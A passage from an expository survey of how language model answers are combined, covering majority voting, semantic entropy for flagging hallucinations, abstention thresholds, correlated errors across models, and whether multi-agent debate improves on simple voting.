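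Althoubi tried seven methods of giving more weight to confident answers on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. The weighted vote rarely chose a different answer, and when it did, it was right only 56% of the time.

### Disagreement as a warning

Even when a vote cannot find the right answer, the spread of the votes can show that the model is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues measure that spread with semantic entropy. After grouping a model's sampled answers by meaning, they calculate

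*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If ten answers all mean the same thing, *H* is zero. It is 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings and 2.30 if all ten differ. A system can then flag answers above a chosen value or decline to give them.

When LLaMA 2 Chat 70B was asked which country's national music is fado, every sampled answer was Portugal, so the entropy was zero. Its sampled answers about what the protein STARD10 does disagreed, giving it roles in cell movement, meiosis and fat metabolism. The model's main answer described yet another role, and the high entropy correctly marked that answer as a likely hallucination.

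Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy in 2024 on 30 combinations of tasks and models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning.

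*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies the errors that resampling misses, where all of a model's samples give the same wrong answer. According to Althoubi, semantic entropy scored 0.46 in that study when the errors were consistent, slightly worse than chance, and 0.88 when they were not. But a different model often did not share the consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors.

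### Pooling different models

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, tested whether a team of different models can catch an error that one model repeats. They divide a fixed number of samples equally among the models, group all the answers by meaning, return the answer from the largest group and calculate the entropy of the whole pool. Suppose one of four models gives the same wrong answer in all ten of its samples, and the other three always give the right one. The first model's own entropy is zero, so it seems certain of its wrong answer. In the pool, 30 right answers outvote its ten wrong ones, and the entropy is 0.56.

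Till and colleagues drew their teams from 15 models with 6 billion to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks, including grade-school maths, GPQA Diamond, eight subject tests and TruthfulQA. Each team gave about 40 answers per question. To control for the amount of computing, they compared each team with each of its members giving the same number of answers alone.

Each team's score was compared with the scores of its best, median and worst members. The best member is a demanding standard because it was identified from the test results, which a designer choosing a model in advance would not have.

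The gains below are averages for 586 teams of strong, well-matched models, which Till and colleagues selected using a separate set of tasks. The last column measures accuracy on the questions the system still answers as it withholds more and more of its least certain answers. All the gains are relative, so if a team's best member scores 75%, a gain of 1.3% brings the team to 76%.

| Compared with | Accuracy | Error detection (AUROC) | Accuracy with abstention |
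|---|---|---|---|
| Best member | +1.3% | +1.8% | +2.8% |
| Median member | +3.7% | +5.6% | +5.4% |
| Worst member | +9.7% | +18.8% | +16.2% |

Of the teams, 92% were more accurate than their best member and 99% were more accurate than their median member. The teams overlap heavily because they all come from the same 15 models, so these percentages are weaker evidence than 586 separate experiments. The gain over the best member is small. Pooling seems most valuable when nobody knows in advance which model suits the task, since it avoids the much larger loss from picking the wrong one.

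The benefit of combining models depends heavily on how similar the members are in ability. Among teams chosen only for having members of similar ability, whether strong or weak, 68% beat their best member at detecting errors. Weak members often disagree with a correct answer, which raises the entropy and makes the answer look doubtful. Combining models helped strong ones more than weak ones. Till and colleagues suggest that strong models' mistakes are less random, so a model repeats them across its own samples, but other models may not make them.

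A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member when the voters differ in accuracy. If three independent voters are right 80%, 60% and 60% of the time on a two-option question, their majority is right 74% of the time. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, found that a majority vote of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B scored 3.5 percentage points below the best of the three across four tests. An aggregator scored 4.6 points above the best model after learning, from questions with known answers, how much to trust each model and each pattern of agreement.

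Ma and Zhang are also cautious about mixed groups. They let one reasoning model overrule another's vote when enough of the first model's eight responses agreed. A stronger model could improve a weaker one's results, but no pairing reliably beat the stronger model alone. This does not contradict the results for well-matched teams, because the rule treats one model's vote as the default instead of pooling all the answers equally, and Ma and Zhang tested only three models. But it does mean that the right comparison for any proposed team is the strongest available model, sampled several times.

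Till and colleagues also point out that several models that share a mistake can outweigh a lone expert. Popular misconceptions make this more likely on TruthfulQA, but they report only averages over the 11 tasks, so the overall gain does not show whether pooling helped there.

### Abstaining when agreement is low

A designer can also set a minimum number of matching votes and have the group abstain if no answer reaches it. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) study this using three measures. Yield is the share of questions the group answers, trust is the share of those answers that are correct, and accuracy is yield multiplied by trust.

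Raising the threshold cannot increase yield or accuracy, because it only removes answers. It increases trust if it removes a larger proportion of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The table shows this for five independent voters who each choose the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time.

| Votes required | Yield | Trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
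| Most votes wins | 100% | 51% | 51% |
| 3 of 5 | 49% | 65% | 32% |
| 4 of 5 | 11% | 81% | 9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1% | 91% | 1% |

The group leaves so many questions unanswered here because every question is hard. A real set of questions usually includes many easy ones, which the group still answers because the models agree on them.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested thresholds on 500 clinical reports from two Philadelphia hospitals. Copies of Llama-3-8B had to extract three facts about each patient's heart. Strict thresholds raised trust from 94% to 98% for the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, from 85% to 94% for the severity of a narrowed mitral valve, and from 70% to 93% for the severity of a leaking mitral valve. A simple vote raised accuracy by at most four percentage points on any of these facts. The researchers describe the loss of yield and accuracy as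 relatively modest, and suggest using the method where a person can handle the unanswered cases.

Thresholds worked less well on some arithmetic. When 50 copies of Llama-3-70B answered without showing their work, strict thresholds raised trust from 61% to 88% on multiplication, but only from 48% to 65% on expressions with several operations. About a third of the answers that met the threshold on those expressions were still wrong.

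To explain such cases, Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues define a question's deceptiveness, δ, as the number of votes for the most popular wrong answer divided by the combined votes for that answer and the right one. In their model, as the group grows, a simple vote becomes certain to be right if δ is below one half and certain to be wrong if it is above. Random guesses spread over other answers slow this down but do not change the outcome. On a deceptive question, a larger group is also more likely to pass a given threshold with the wrong answer.

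High agreement among samples is not a reliable sign of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond, probably because many of its questions are deceptive for the models tested so far. On the questions where Bahuguna's samples agreed most, the vote was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Larger models can have the same problem. Althoubi cites a finding by Ding that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions on which more than 80% of its samples agreed, though Ding's data came from students' runs that did not record the exact model version. A designer therefore has to choose an agreement threshold using questions with known answers that resemble the ones the system will receive, because a threshold that works on clinical reports may fail on graduate-level science.

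### Votes on free text

All these methods depend on deciding which answers match, and Till and colleagues used only tasks where a program could do this. With free text, a matching rule that is too strict can make a model seem uncertain and can also split the correct vote. Suppose that three of ten samples date an event to 1998, three to 1 October 1998 and four to 1999. If the rule treats the first two dates as different answers, 1999 wins even though six samples give the correct year, 1998. A rule that is too loose can merge different answers, such as the drug targets KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, which differ by one letter.

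One option, used in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), is to have a language model read all the responses and select the one most consistent with the others. This can work even when no two responses match. If the answer is a list of names, for example, the model can choose the list whose entries appear most often in the other lists. But the selecting model can also make mistakes, so the theorems about counting votes no longer apply directly. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) instead converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, treats those numbers as a point in a space, and looks for agreement in how the points are arranged.

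Longer texts are even harder to vote on because two summaries or biographies may agree on some claims and conflict on others. When Choi and colleagues extended their experiments to summaries of news articles, they found no straightforward way to vote on them and reported the best single model's score instead. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by checking one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. They treated a claim as doubtful when the entropy across these answers and the original claim was high. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

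Voting on whole texts takes far fewer model calls than checking claims separately, but it can miss errors in the winning text. The biography that agrees best with the others overall may still contain a false date that none of them include.

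## Errors that models share

When one language model gets a question wrong, other models are more likely than usual to get it wrong too, which violates the assumption in Condorcet's theorem that voters err independently. The gain from voting therefore depends on how closely the models' errors are related, as well as on how accurate the models are.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

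To compare two models, give each a score of 1 on every question it gets wrong and 0 on every question it gets right. Their error correlation, written ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores. It is zero if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of questions that both get wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

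If two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ erred independently, both would be wrong on a fraction *p*₁*p*₂ of questions. Any difference from that fraction comes from the correlation ρ between their errors. Two models that each err on 20% of questions would both be wrong on 4% if ρ were zero, but on 12% if ρ were 0.5.

Models can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. All three chatbots failed on Adam Kalai's dissertation, but they gave three different titles, so comparing them exposed the failure. Voting is least reliable when the wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore distinguishes how often both models fail when at least one does from how often their wrong answers match when both fail. On true-or-false questions, two models that are both wrong must give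 the same answer, because only one wrong answer is possible.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose *N* models each have error rate *p* and every pair has error correlation ρ. Each model's score then has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of scores has covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The share of models that get a question wrong is the average of the *N* scores. Adding up the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, then dividing by *N*², gives that average a variance of

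(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With independent errors the last factor is 1, and the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows. With correlated errors it never falls below ρ*p*(1 − *p*). A group of *M* independent voters would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*, so the correlated group is worth

*M* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. This is the effective number of votes, a formula borrowed from survey sampling. Nine voters with ρ = 0.44 count as 9/4.52, or about two. Another hundred voters like them would raise the figure only to 2.25, and no number of them could raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 2.3.

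Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

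On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when Kohli gave these methods the correct labels. But some of the errors may be defensible, because a third of the questions came from those that human annotators disagreed on most.

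The effective number of votes describes variance, so it does not show whether a panel will beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for online shopping. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every judge in it. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt added much less to the panel than a new family did.

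### A limit on large groups

How much error remains if the group grows without limit? Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, answer this for true-or-false questions, using a model in which some questions are harder for everyone. Each question has a common component *U*, which is low when the question is hard, and each model *j* has its own random component ξⱼ. Both follow a standard normal distribution. Model *j* errs when

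√ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ < τ

where the threshold τ is set to match the model's error rate. For a rate of 20%, τ is −0.84.

In an infinite group, the individual components average out. Most members are then wrong exactly when √ρ *U* is below τ, which happens with probability Φ(τ/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each member has a 20% error rate and ρ = 0.5, the majority is wrong with probability Φ(−1.19), or about 12%. This probability is 3% for ρ = 0.2 and 17% for ρ = 0.8. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers does better under these assumptions.

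The ρ in this limit is the correlation between the hidden continuous scores, which is larger than the correlation between the observed right-or-wrong scores. With 20% individual error, a hidden correlation of 0.5 produces an observed correlation of about 0.29. Using 0.29 in the formula by mistake would give a remaining error of 6%, half the correct figure.

Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average hidden correlation of 0.55 among 12 language models, including GPT-5-chat, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on medical exam questions. Their statistical model also reproduced fairly well how often a given number of the 12 failed at once, but it does worse for much larger groups.

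### Questions that every model gets wrong

A method that selects one of the members' answers must fail whenever all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the rate at which this happens β, so the accuracy of any vote or other selection method is at most 1 − β. Correlations between pairs of models cannot reveal β, as an example with two groups of three models and four true-or-false questions shows:

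| Question | Wrong among A, B and C | Wrong among D, E and F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | D, E and F |
| 2 | A and C | D |
| 3 | B and C | E |
| 4 | None | F |

Every model gets two of the four questions wrong, and every pair within a group fails together on one, so all the error correlations are zero. D, E and F all fail on question 1, so selecting from their answers can get at most three questions right. At least one of A, B and C is right on every question, so selecting from their answers could get all four right. But a majority vote gets only one question right for A, B and C, compared with three for D, E and F. A low β therefore leaves room for improvement that majority voting may not achieve.

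Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all fail on the same problem. They all failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a selector that always picked a correct answer when at least one model gave one would have scored about 11 percentage points higher. The hidden-score model, fitted to the same data, predicts that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of the problems.

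The excess suggests that all the models fail a few problems for a common reason, which a smooth spread of difficulty cannot represent. It was absent for pairs of models and grew steadily with group size, which may be why Turkmen and colleagues found a good fit with 12 models. But 17 problems are a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Any mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the measured rate, since they count against every model.

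Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how often at least one model in a group can solve a question, because with four options and dozens of models, one is likely to pick the right letter by luck. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, there were ten (12.7%) that every model tested got wrong.

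Finding the right answer among the members' answers is also hard. On an easier mix of questions, Chen tried four routers, which choose a model from the question alone. The best captured about 9% of the possible gain, which could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini, used as a router, sent every question to the model with the best overall score.

An aggregator that reads the members' reasoning has more information than one that only counts their answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that arranges the members' reasoning as a tree, branching where they diverge, and has a model compare the evidence on each branch. With Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat majority voting by an average of about 3.2 percentage points. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right,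 it recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on grade-school maths and 82% on competition maths.

### How often wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of matching wrong answers. They took existing multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and, for every pair of models, looked only at the questions both got wrong.

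| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more frequent matches. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information. Accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added more than 5 points. These patterns also distort grading when one model grades another, because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

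Newer models agree even more on questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

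Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. The models do make matching errors, but the panel also mixed strong and weak models, with scores from 0.577 to 0.905. The vote did much better than the average member, which scored about 0.75, and beat 11 of the 15 models. If 15 models picked options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the figure of 98.4% is also less impressive than it looks.

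Gorbett and colleagues found a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three tests, covering reading comprehension, inference and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that pairs of models jointly accepted were false, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. The contradictions alone showed that at least 2% to 11% were false. The method misses errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

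### Where shared errors come from

Some shared errors, perhaps including the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, come from folklore in the models' shared training data. Models can also make the same errors because they are built on the same base model. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, which are closely related, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed in the HELM data. Kim and colleagues found an even higher rate, 99.9%, for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, although they knew of no public statement linking the two. Yang and colleagues also attribute shared errors to preferences acquired in post-training and to cues in a prompt given to all the models.

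Many models choose some of the same wrong options. Two of the five Colombian questions that every model missed had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and the models chose a more concrete option. Kohli found a similar bias towards one label. When all nine judges were wrong, "contradiction" accounted for 51% of their wrong labels, though it was the right label for only 16.5% of the questions.

Flaws in the test can also cause shared errors. Several of the hardest Colombian questions were about a document that the models had not received, or a court ruling too recent for their training data. One had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Changing the models would not fix such questions, though access to the missing documents would help with some of them.

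People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by commissioning several versions of a program and letting them vote, a method known as N-version programming. They assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment.

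Knight and Leveson ran the 27 finished programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Even if each program had failed on 1% of inputs, independent failures would make eight fail on the same input less than once in 5,000 repetitions of the whole experiment. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. Knight and Leveson suggest that people tend to make mistakes on the same parts of a difficult problem, such as the treatment of boundary cases.

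This explanation may apply to language models too, but Kohli's results suggest that it is incomplete. Differences in difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human annotators, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5% when questions were divided more finely by difficulty. This measure may miss questions that are hard for models but easy for people.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Hatton showing that several versions of a program can still give useful gains in reliability when their failures are not independent. It also cites Bishop, who traced many of the faults that versions share to gaps and ambiguities in the specification. A vague prompt could likewise cause shared errors in a panel of models.

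### Why strong models can still gain from pooling

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, but they measured agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. There are fewer such questions when both models are strong, so this result can be consistent with Till and colleagues' finding that strong, well-matched teams gained more from pooling than weak ones did.

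Strong models can make more similar errors than weak ones and still bring fewer shared errors to a vote, because they err less often. Suppose two weak models each err on 40% of questions, with an error correlation of 0.2, and their wrong answers match in half the cases where both err. They give the same wrong answer on about 10% of all questions. If two strong models each err on 10% of questions, with a correlation of 0.4, and their wrong answers match in 80% of the cases where both err, they give the same wrong answer on about 4% of all questions.

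Till and colleagues' comparison also favours mixed teams, because the alternative was to sample one model many times. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between samples from the best model, compared with 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. Combining three different models from this group beat combining three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On MATH-500, where the correlation between models was higher, at 0.59, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. If models keep becoming more alike, the advantage of mixing them will probably shrink.

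When models differ in ability, a majority vote can do worse than the best model alone. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. The vote scored on average 2 points lower on an easier mix of tests and 10 points lower on a harder one, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

Gorbett and colleagues show that the accuracy of models can matter more than their independence from each other. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge claims in five datasets, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share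 rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula for two models shows why the effect is so small. If each model errs 20% of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint failures from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces them to 6.8%. Replacing an accurate model with a less accurate one from another family can therefore increase shared errors.

### Choosing members for diversity

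Turkmen and colleagues prove that, for true-or-false questions, the best team of a given size consists of the most accurate models if their errors are independent. For correlated models, they build the team one model at a time, each time choosing the model that adds the most information about the right answer beyond what the team already provides. This method requires a set of questions with known answers.

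One study tested an information-based method for choosing a team of models, using medical exam questions recast as true-or-false. Picking the most accurate models meant choosing four from OpenAI in a row. The information-based method started with two OpenAI models, then added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its team of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A third method, which penalised similar answers more heavily, chose the weak Llama 3.1 8B as its second member, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

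Tieman and Markou select diverse teams of models without an answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the responses of each pair compressed together. Two texts built in similar ways take up less space when compressed as one file. They repeated the measurement on scrambled copies to remove the effects of length and of the mix of characters. They then took the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible teams of five and compared them with teams of similar ability on ten benchmarks. A team answered only when at least three members agreed.

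| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten benchmarks, diverse teams | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| All ten benchmarks, comparison teams | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, diverse teams | 11.2 | 42.7 | 46.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, comparison teams | 12.4 | 47.0 | 40.6 |

On average, diverse teams gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. Wrong answers fell on all ten benchmarks, and correct answers rose on nine. Choosing teams whose responses differed in meaning achieved less than half that reduction in wrong answers. When the voting rule required four of the five members to agree, the diverse teams answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they answered.

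The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that most of the models get wrong. Diverse teams gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions there, the largest reduction on any benchmark, but also 1.2 fewer correct ones. They left 5.5 more questions unanswered because their members agreed less often and so formed fewer majorities, whether correct or wrong. The answers they did give were no more reliable than those of the comparison teams, with about 21% correct in both cases.

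## What debate adds to voting

A vote can only pick from the answers the models already have, and it goes wrong when too many of them make the same mistake. Debate could do better, because a model that reads another's reasoning may detect an error in its own. But most debates also end in a vote, so a group can beat a single model after debating even if the exchange contributed nothing. To isolate the effect of the exchange, researchers have to compare the debate with a vote among the same models without it.

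### The original procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with three copies of GPT-3.5 in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each copy first answered alone, then received the others' full responses, including their reasoning, and was asked to update its answer. Most experiments used two rounds. Prompts that made the copies less likely to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

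In one example, ChatGPT and Google's Bard had to work out how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB per minute if a 20-minute interruption 40% of the way through forces it to start again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT changed its own to 160, which is correct because the download loses 40 minutes of progress, waits 20 minutes and then takes 100 minutes to run in full. A vote on the opening answers could not have produced 160, because neither model had given it. On 20 problems of this kind, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two solved 17 by debating.

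The main results, in percent, were these. "Self-critique" means that one copy reviewed its own answer.

| Task | One copy | Self-critique | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school maths | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

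On grade-school maths, debate beat voting by four questions out of 100, which is within the margin of error. Du and colleagues left voting out of the last three tasks because individual responses are hard to compare. This is true of biographies, but voting would have been easy on MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test. Without that comparison, the factuality results show that debate did better than one copy of GPT-3.5, but not that the exchange between copies caused the improvement.

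The copies wrote short biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists and often disagreed about dates and institutions. During the debate, they tended to drop the facts they disagreed on, which amounts to abstaining on individual claims. Sometimes they settled on one version instead, which was more accurate on average but not always right. When all the copies began with the same claim, it was very hard to get any of them to change it.

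The scoring probably favoured this behaviour. ChatGPT compared each biography with a list of reference facts and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for each fact, and the score ignored the "uncertain" answers. A biography would therefore not be penalised for omitting a disputed date or for inventing a prize that contradicts nothing on the list. The rise from 66% to 74% does suggest that the biographies contradicted fewer known facts, but it doesn't show how many true facts the copies dropped or how many inventions they kept.

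### The same models, voting first

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of debate from the effect of having several answers. Five copies of a model answered a question, and the researchers counted the votes before any copy had received another's answer. They then ran debates of two, three and five rounds and counted again. In some debates every copy received every answer, in others each received only a few, and in a third kind a central copy rewrote the answers for the rest. The seven tests covered arithmetic, grade-school maths (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two replies people had preferred.

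| Average over seven tests | One copy | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The middle column gives debate an advantage because it reports the best of nine debate set-ups, chosen after the results were known. Voting still did better on average with both models.

Much of Qwen's gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate that performed best on average scored 76%, lower than a single copy of the model. Without that test, both average about 73%. Debate was slightly ahead on professional medicine, with 219 right answers out of 272 to the vote's 216, and it also led narrowly on formal logic, common sense and reply preferences. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is left out. These results show that a vote usually gets the same benefit with much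 less computation, but I would not conclude from them that debate is worse than voting in general.

Results were similar with larger models. With three copies of GPT-4, a one-round debate scored within about a point of the vote on all four tests that Choi and colleagues tried. Longer debates did not help, and the Qwen average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

Part of the conflict with the 2023 results may come from how final answers were extracted from the models' output. When Choi and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with the earlier extraction rule, debate beat voting by 75% to 67%. When they told each copy to mark its final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%. The earlier rule had missed many correct answers, so some of debate's apparent advantage probably came from tidier formatting.

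### Why expected accuracy can stand still

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which debaters only count answers. Each debater keeps a tally for every possible answer. An answer's share of the total is both the debater's credence in it and the probability that the debater gives it. After each round, the debater adds one to the matching tally for each answer it has read, including its own.

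Let the right answer hold *a* of a total of *A*, so that the member's credence in it is *p* = *a*/*A*. If each of the *N* answers it reads is right with the same probability *p*, then *Np* of them are right on average. Its expected credence after the round is

(*a* + *Np*)/(*A* + *N*) = (*Ap* + *Np*)/(*A* + *N*) = *p*

A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Suppose a member's tally is 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, which gives it a credence of 0.6 in the right answer. It then reads five answers, each right with probability 0.6. If all five are right, its credence rises to 8/10. If none are, it falls to 3/10. On average three are right, so its expected credence stays at 6/10.

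The theorem is about one member's credence, so the effect on the vote needs a separate calculation. Five members with a credence of 0.6 in the right answer reach the right verdict 68% of the time if they vote straight away. After one exchange, this falls to 67%, because the same five answers have pushed every member in the same direction. If the members start at 0.4, the exchange raises the vote's accuracy from 32% to 33%, because added randomness helps a group that would usually be wrong. The exchange has very little effect in either case, and nearly all the benefit of the group comes from the margin between the right answer and its rivals, which voting already uses.

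The proof needs each member's credence to equal the average credence of those it reads. Identical copies that all read one another satisfy this, but three copies in a line, where only the middle one reads both others, may not. A more serious limitation is that members in this model ignore arguments. In the model, reading "120 minutes" and "100 minutes" could never make "160 minutes" more likely, but it did in the download example.

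The measurements also fit the theorem less well than they first appear to. Choi and colleagues plot the members' average accuracy over five rounds, and it stays nearly constant on most tests, though on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%. But the plots seem to begin after the first exchange, since Qwen's arithmetic accuracy starts at 54%, while a single copy scored 81%. If so, accuracy fell by a third in the first exchange and was stable only afterwards. A more direct test supported the theorem better. The researchers ran the next round of a formal-logic debate five times from the same starting point, and in all six comparisons the average accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of its level before that round.

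Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, models debate as a series of rounds, each of which corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Average accuracy then rises if it starts below *c*/(*c* + *s*) and falls if it starts above. With *c* = 30% and *s* = 10%, the dividing line is 75%, so one round raises a group's accuracy from 60% to 66% but lowers it from 90% to 84%. This would explain why debate helps more on hard tests than on easy ones, although real debaters do not have fixed rates, because how often they change an answer depends heavily on the others' answers.

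### When most members start out wrong

Estornell and Liu model that dependence. In their theory, a model infers which underlying concept best explains the question and its peers' responses, and answers accordingly. Each response multiplies a concept's odds by how well the concept explains that response. Suppose a model initially rates the truth ten times as likely as a popular myth, and each response that repeats the myth doubles the myth's odds. After four such responses, the odds favor the myth by 16 to 10.

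As the number of identical copies grows, the chance that another round of debate changes their favoured concept provably approaches zero. A larger group therefore tends to settle on whatever view is already dominant. Average accuracy after the last round also provably falls as more members share a misconception. The danger comes from treating every response as new evidence, even when the copies learned the same misconception.

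These results cover the direction of change and very large groups, so they give no error rate for a panel of three or five. In experiments with six copies of a model and ten rounds, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 88%. On TruthfulQA, the test built around popular falsehoods, its accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%, and Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral gained 2 to 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3. Estornell and Liu did not compare these debates with a vote, so much of the large gain on arithmetic may come from having six answers.

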